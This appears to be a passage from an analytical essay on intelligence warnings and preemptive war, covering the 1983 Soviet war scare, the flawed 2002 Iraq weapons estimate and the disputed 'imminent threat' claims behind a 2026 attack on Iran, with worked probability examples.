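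The London office's political officers did not believe that a surprise attack was coming, but they sent Moscow the evidence it had asked for. The office took a report about a cruise missile exercise at Greenham Common from a British newspaper and sent it as a top-priority cable marked "of strategic importance". A junior officer sent another urgent message after listening to the BBC. Moscow had asked for evidence of blood drives, so the office reported a local campaign for blood donors, and headquarters praised that report as especially interesting. The Advisory Board called this a "self-reinforcing cycle", in which the leaders' fear led to more reports, which made them more afraid.

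A blood drive is about as likely in a peaceful month as in the month before a war, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1. A thousand such reports should not change the odds of attack. But the London reports usually reached Moscow without their sources, so headquarters could not tell that some of them were ordinary news. The number of reports partly reflected how worried Moscow already was. A retrieval-augmented forecaster would have the same fault if officials kept telling it to search only for signs of attack.

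Files from East Germany's security service, the Stasi, show in more detail how the intelligence was collected. In *Forecasting Nuclear War*, Schaefer, Jones and Fischer describe a catalogue of 292 indicators, which included activity in the White House car park. The KGB created 300 posts to transmit and evaluate the reports. By 1986 the Stasi could cover 226 of the indicators to some degree. Markus Wolf, who ran its foreign intelligence service, wanted constant checks on whether developments really amounted to a crisis. In 1984 a senior KGB officer told him that they had to avoid being deceived by their own indicators.

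Fischer, a retired CIA officer, found no sign in these files that either service had ranked or weighted the indicators, or decided how many would add up to a warning. That is hard to reconcile with a model containing 40,000 weighted elements. The American report may describe a computer model of the balance of power, while the Stasi files may describe a separate checklist for spies with the same name. Or the Americans' informants may have made the model sound more finished than it was.

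### How close did war come in 1983?

From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO held Able Archer, an annual exercise in which its headquarters practised releasing nuclear weapons. Soviet air forces in East Germany and Poland went on heightened alert, moved nuclear weapons out of storage by helicopter and stopped nearly all flights except intelligence missions. Leonard Perroots, an American air force intelligence chief in Europe during the exercise, estimated in his *End of Tour Report Addendum* (1989) that at least 108 fighter-bombers should have been on 30-minute alert. One squadron had an unexpected weight and balance problem, which suggested to his analysts that it was loading weapons it had never loaded before.

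Perroots advised against raising the alert level of American forces in response. The Advisory Board thought that this decision was right, but that officers had made it by instinct, without guidance from Washington. The Board concluded that some Soviet forces had been preparing to preempt or counter a NATO attack, though the depth of Soviet concern was "difficult to gauge".

The historian Simon Miles thinks the danger is largely a myth. *The War Scare That Wasn't* argues that the warning system was still a research project in November 1983. About a month before the Able Archer exercise, the KGB's head of foreign intelligence told the Stasi that the fundamental decisions about the system had not yet been made. The East German military knew the exercise's script in advance and noted that its nuclear stage did not reflect NATO's real view of the world. The Stasi's best spy at NATO headquarters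 saw no preparations for war. Soviet officers were listening to NATO's nuclear release network and believed they would recognise a real order. Memoirs by Soviet officials describe the shooting down of a Korean airliner that September as the most dangerous event of the period and do not mention Able Archer.

As for the alert, Miles (2021), in *The Mythical War Scare of 1983*, replies that Perroots's memo does not prove that the aircraft carried live nuclear weapons. His own evidence is also incomplete, because he relies heavily on the files of Soviet allies and the KGB's archives remain closed. Soviet leaders may have had fears they did not share with East Berlin or Prague.

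The National Security Archive (2025), a research group in Washington, has published evidence on the other side. According to a confidential Soviet military analysis from February 1984, NATO's recent exercises were difficult to distinguish from preparations for large-scale aggression. CIA officials, replying to Perroots in 1989, called the Soviet air forces' alert "a worrisome episode". The Archive also reported that the State Department deleted 15 pages about Able Archer, including Perroots's memo, from its official history after courts upheld the CIA's refusal to release the original memo.

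These accounts are compatible if Soviet air commanders took precautions while the Politburo never considered striking first, and that seems the best reading of the evidence so far. The reports from London show how a warning system can distort its own inputs, but there is no good evidence that VRYAN's score brought the Soviet Union close to starting a war.

Six weeks earlier, a Soviet satellite system indicated that American missiles were on their way, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. This incident may be a better test of how Soviet officers treated a machine's warning. Torigian (2021), reviewing Miles's work in *Article Review 1024*, suggests that Soviet officers may have been reluctant to believe such a system because they thought an American attack unlikely. If so, the low base rate they assumed protected them from acting on a false alarm, and a government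 whose other warning system had persuaded it that war was probable might have reacted differently to the same signal.

American analysts made a different mistake. In two estimates in 1984, they wrote that they believed "strongly" that Soviet leaders did not perceive a genuine danger of imminent conflict. The Advisory Board wanted them instead to estimate the probability of each possible explanation and the harm that wrongly rejecting it would do. Suppose there was an 80% chance that Soviet alarm was propaganda and a 20% chance that it was real. If wrongly dismissing real fear would do 100 units of harm and wrongly believing propaganda would do 5, the expected harm would be 20 from dismissing the alarm and 4 from believing it. In that case, even though the fear probably wasn't real, Washington should have acted as if it might be, for example by giving Moscow more notice of exercises.

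### Iraq: certain about the weapons, unsure about an attack

In October 2002 the American intelligence agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate, their most formal kind of joint assessment, on Iraq's weapons programmes. Senators had asked for it in September, and the agencies wrote it in about three weeks. It included a list of confidence levels:

| Confidence | Judgement |
|---|---|
| High | Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was continuing its weapons programmes |
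| High | Iraq could build a nuclear weapon within months to a year of getting enough fissile material |
| Moderate | Iraq had no nuclear weapon yet, but was likely to have one by 2007 to 2009 |
| Low | When Saddam Hussein would use weapons of mass destruction |
| Low | Whether he would attack the United States itself by clandestine means |
| Low | Whether, in desperation, he would share such weapons with al-Qaeda |

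The agencies were therefore least confident about the questions that mattered most to a claim of self-defence. At a closed hearing that month, Senator Carl Levin asked an intelligence official how likely Saddam was to start an attack with these weapons, and the official thought the likelihood was low for the foreseeable future. Levin then asked how likely Saddam was to use them if the United States attacked first, and the official answered "pretty high". George Tenet, the director of the CIA, made the exchange public in a letter on 7 October.

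Those are the two conditional forecasts that a decision to strike requires, and both counted against invading. Suppose there was a 90% chance that Iraq had the weapons, and a 5% chance that it would use them unprovoked if it had them. The probability of an unprovoked attack with them would then be 0.9 × 0.05, or 4.5%. The public argument was mostly about whether Iraq had the weapons, though the small chance that it would use them did more to keep the risk low.

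The best-known evidence for the biological weapons came from Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi, an Iraqi chemical engineer who sought asylum in Germany in 1999. He told German intelligence officers that he had worked on mobile laboratories that made biological weapons. The US Defense Intelligence Agency gave him the code name "Curveball". The Pentagon's human intelligence service circulated almost 100 reports based on his claims, but CIA officers did not question him until March 2004. Some CIA officers doubted his reliability before the war. They and the agency's leaders later gave conflicting accounts of whether the leaders had been told about those doubts.

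Much of the nuclear case rested on Iraq's attempts to buy aluminium tubes. CIA analysts thought the tubes were for centrifuges, which enrich uranium. Experts at the Department of Energy, which knows more about centrifuges, thought the tubes were more likely to be for rockets, and the State Department's intelligence bureau agreed. The estimate recorded this disagreement.

Many of these doubts did not reach decision-makers. The government published a shorter version of the estimate that left out most of the caveats and did not name the dissenting agencies. A presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb later found that the president's daily intelligence briefs had been, if anything, more alarmist than the estimate. The Washington Post reported in 2004 that no more than six senators had read beyond the estimate's summary before the Senate voted 77 to 23 to authorise war.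 On 5 February 2003 Colin Powell, the secretary of state, told the UN Security Council about the mobile laboratories and described the source as an eyewitness. The invasion began on 20 March.

The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion, found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons. It concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile and ended its nuclear programme in 1991, though Saddam had hoped to rebuild his weapons programmes once sanctions ended. The tubes were for rockets. The CIA withdrew Curveball's reports in 2004, and in 2011 he told the Guardian that he had made up the story to help bring down Saddam.

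The Silberman–Robb commission concluded that US intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgements about Iraq's weapons. The Senate Intelligence Committee's 2004 report criticised "layering", in which analysts built new assessments on old ones without carrying forward the uncertainty. If a conclusion requires four independent claims to be true, each 90% likely, it is only about 66% likely, but an analyst who treats each claim as a fact will report it as certain.

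Analysts also tended to explain missing evidence as proof that Iraq was good at hiding things. But if finding weapons would make their existence more likely, a serious search that finds none has to make it less likely. Suppose the initial probability was 90%, and a search would find existing weapons nine times in ten. After the search failed, the probability would be

(0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1) ≈ 0.47

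UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002, carried out more than 700 inspections before the war, and found no stockpiles. The inspectors would probably have had less than a nine-in-ten chance of finding hidden weapons, but their results should still have lowered the estimated probability that Iraq had them. Lord Butler's 2004 review of British intelligence expressed surprise that officials had not re-evaluated their intelligence in early 2003 as the negative results accumulated.

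Curveball was the source of almost 100 reports, so the agency would have had to rerun a forecast without any of them to see how much it depended on him. Removing one report at a time would not have shown this. The agency could remove them all together only if it recorded who had supplied each claim.

A better estimate might not have prevented the war. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued that Iraq's history and secrecy made it reasonable to suspect that it had weapons of mass destruction, but not to be so sure. Paul Pillar, who oversaw American intelligence analysis on the Middle East at the time, wrote in 2006 that the administration had used intelligence to justify a decision it had already made. If Pillar is right, a well-calibrated forecast might have changed some votes in Congress but not the president's mind.

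### Iran: whose attack was imminent?

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Two days later Secretary of State Marco Rubio gave a reason that depended on predicting what two other governments would do. He said the administration had expected Israel to attack Iran and knew Iran would respond by attacking American forces. The United States struck first to limit the damage, he said, because "we were not going to sit there and absorb a blow". The Washington Examiner's *Rubio says ‘imminent’ Iranian threat to US was knowing it would respond* reported that this was one of a "flurry" of explanations the administration gave that day.

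Other officials gave reasons that implied quite different forecasts:

| Source | Reason given | What the government had to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Rubio | Iran would retaliate against American forces for an Israeli attack | An Israeli attack, then an Iranian response |
| Pete Hegseth, secretary of defence | Iran was planning preemptive strikes | An Iranian attack |
| Hegseth | Iran's missiles and drones would become a "protective shield" for nuclear blackmail | Blackmail at some later date |
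| White House, 1 March | An "imminent nuclear threat" | A nuclear danger in the near future |
| Karoline Leavitt, press secretary, 17 March | Iran was going to attack the United States first | An Iranian attack |

Hegseth's point about the shield is an argument for preventive war, while the others are at least presented as arguments for preemption. The Arms Control Association notes that, in Rubio's account, the Iranian strikes would have been a response to Israel, not a first strike. It also reports that, on the day the war began, an American official indicated there was no imminent threat from a nuclear weapon.

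Rubio's claim depends on at least two probabilities, but he gave none. Suppose there was an 80% chance that Israel would attack, and a 70% chance that Iran would then attack American forces. The chance of both is 0.8 × 0.7, or 56%. An official who was fairly confident of each step could easily overlook how much lower the combined figure is. If there was also a 5% chance that Iran would attack American forces even if Israel did not attack, the total chance of an Iranian attack on them rises to 57%.

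That total depends heavily on Israel's decision, which Washington could influence. If American pressure had cut the chance of an Israeli attack to 20%, the chance of an Iranian attack on American forces would have fallen to 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.05, or 18%. Joining Israel's attack instead made retaliation almost certain. Rubio's argument therefore works only if the strikes greatly reduced the harm that retaliation could do. In this example, they would have had to reduce it by more than 43% to match doing nothing, before counting anyone the strikes killed.

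Just Security's *Double Preemption, Imminence, and the U.S. Attack Against Iran* (2026) makes the legal version of this objection. It argues that preemptive self-defence is easy to abuse when it depends on one uncertain prediction, and that adding a second makes abuse easier. It allows that such a strike might be justified in theory. Suppose Isabella is about to attack Ira, and Ira has threatened to shoot Usa if Isabella does. If Usa has nothing to do with Isabella's plan and has good evidence of the danger, she may have a case for stopping Ira first. The case is harder to make if Isabella's attack is unjust, because Isabella would then be more to blame than Ira for what followed.

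The United States and Israel had planned the war together for months, and President Trump took pride in having provided the intelligence that let the first strikes target Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Washington also supplies most of Israel's imported weapons, so it had unusual power to stop the Israeli attack it said it feared. This seems decisive against Rubio's account, which treated a jointly planned attack as an outside event that the United States could only predict. Trump contradicted that account within hours.

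The administration could draw a better legal argument from Oakley's view that a long campaign through proxy forces can count as an armed attack. Lawyers would still dispute whether war was necessary while negotiations were under way, but the argument would rest much more on what Iran had already done than on a forecast.

The intelligence behind the claim is still largely hidden. According to reports cited by Just Security, Rubio made a similar argument before the war in a secret meeting with the "Gang of Eight", the senior members of Congress who receive the most sensitive briefings. On 17 March, Joe Kent resigned as director of the National Counterterrorism Center. Fortune (2026) reported that he could not "in good conscience" support the war and did not agree that Iran had posed an imminent threat. According to PBS's *Joe Kent, top counterterrorism official, says Iran posed no imminent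 threat*, Democrats had opposed his appointment because of his past ties to far-right figures and conspiracy theories. Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, still said that Kent's concerns about the war were justified.

CIA director John Ratcliffe disagreed with Kent the next day. He told senators that Iran had been a constant threat for a long time and "posed an immediate threat at this time". His most specific claim was that Iran had "plans to hit" American interests and energy sites in the region. Roll Call's *Threats hearing leaves unanswered questions on Iran war* (2026) pointed out that such plans did not mean strikes were about to begin. Senators from both parties said they had heard no evidence that an imminent Iranian strike had prompted the war.

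Iran could be expected to have plans to hit American bases while American forces were massing nearby. If its government was considering a preemptive strike because it expected an attack, its expectation was correct. The day before the United States attacked, five language models using only public news put the chance of American strikes at 75% or more. On the public evidence, Iran had better grounds to call an attack imminent than the United States did, whether or not that would have justified an Iranian first strike.

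### Can only the president decide?

At the same hearing, Senator Jon Ossoff asked Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, whether the agencies had judged that Iran posed an "imminent nuclear threat". She answered that only the president could determine what was an imminent threat. She had written in her testimony that Iran had made "no efforts" to rebuild its enrichment programme since the American strikes of 2025. *Sen. Ossoff Presses Director of National Intelligence on Imminent Threat*, from Ossoff's office, contrasts that testimony with the White House's claim of a nuclear threat.

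Gabbard repeated her position in the House a day later. According to ABC News' *Gabbard doubles down on deferring to Trump*, Representative Gomez asked why intelligence officials had jobs if the president could ignore them. Leavitt defended the same position on constitutional grounds, writing that voters had entrusted the president alone with such final judgements. She also wrote that he had "strong and compelling evidence" of a coming Iranian attack, but said only that it came from many sources and factors.

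Intelligence scholars rejected Gabbard's answer. In *Gabbard says president, not intelligence community, determines imminent threats. Is that true?*, Jacobson (2026) reports that Stephen Marrin, who directs an intelligence analysis programme at James Madison University, said judging how great and how imminent a threat is "absolutely" falls to the intelligence agencies. Another specialist, Mark Chandler, said the agencies have a duty to warn but should not suggest policy, and that presidents of both parties have sometimes ignored their findings.

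Gabbard was partly right, because "imminent" combines a prediction with a legal and political judgement. Analysts can estimate whether the chance of an attack within a week is 60% or 6%, but the president must decide, with whatever approval Congress and the law require, whether that chance justifies war. By treating these as one question, Gabbard avoided telling senators what the agencies had predicted. If the agencies had been using an AI forecaster, the senators could have asked for its probability estimate, the date of the forecast and the evidence behind it, though officials could have refused to disclose them.

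Later official accounts offer little support for the claim of imminence. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Operation Epic Fury* (2026), which covers events to the end of June, gives the operation's aims as dismantling the Iranian regime's security apparatus, including its missile production and navy, and ensuring that Iran never gets nuclear weapons. These are preventive aims. The administration does not appear to have published the evidence that Leavitt described, though it may exist.

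### Warnings that leave no trace

These three cases are well known because something seemed to go wrong in each, so they can't show how often leaders misuse warnings, but they show that some failures are possible. Soviet spies sent alarming reports that they did not believe. One man's made-up claims about Iraq were the basis for almost 100 intelligence reports. In the Iran case, a government presented an attack that it was helping to plan as somebody else's decision.

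Successful warnings are harder to find in the record. In October 1994 Iraq moved elite divisions towards Kuwait, which it had invaded four years earlier. The United States rushed troops to the region, and the Iraqi divisions withdrew. The warning may have prevented a second invasion, or Saddam may only have been trying to pressure the UN over sanctions. A historian who studied only wars would miss this episode because it did not become one.

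Such cases can make warnings look less accurate than they are. Suppose a government receives 20 warnings of attack, and ten are correct. In six of those ten cases, the government puts its forces on alert and the rival calls off the attack. A historian would see four attacks after 20 warnings and might conclude that only 20% were correct, when the true figure is 50%.

A correct warning also does not have to lead to a first strike. From late 2021, American officials warned that Russia was preparing to invade Ukraine, and on 18 February 2022 President Biden said he was convinced Vladimir Putin had decided to invade. The invasion began six days later. The United States had used the months of warning to send Ukraine weapons, share intelligence with allies and prepare sanctions. Several European governments had doubted the warning, partly because they remembered what American officials had told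 them about Iraq.
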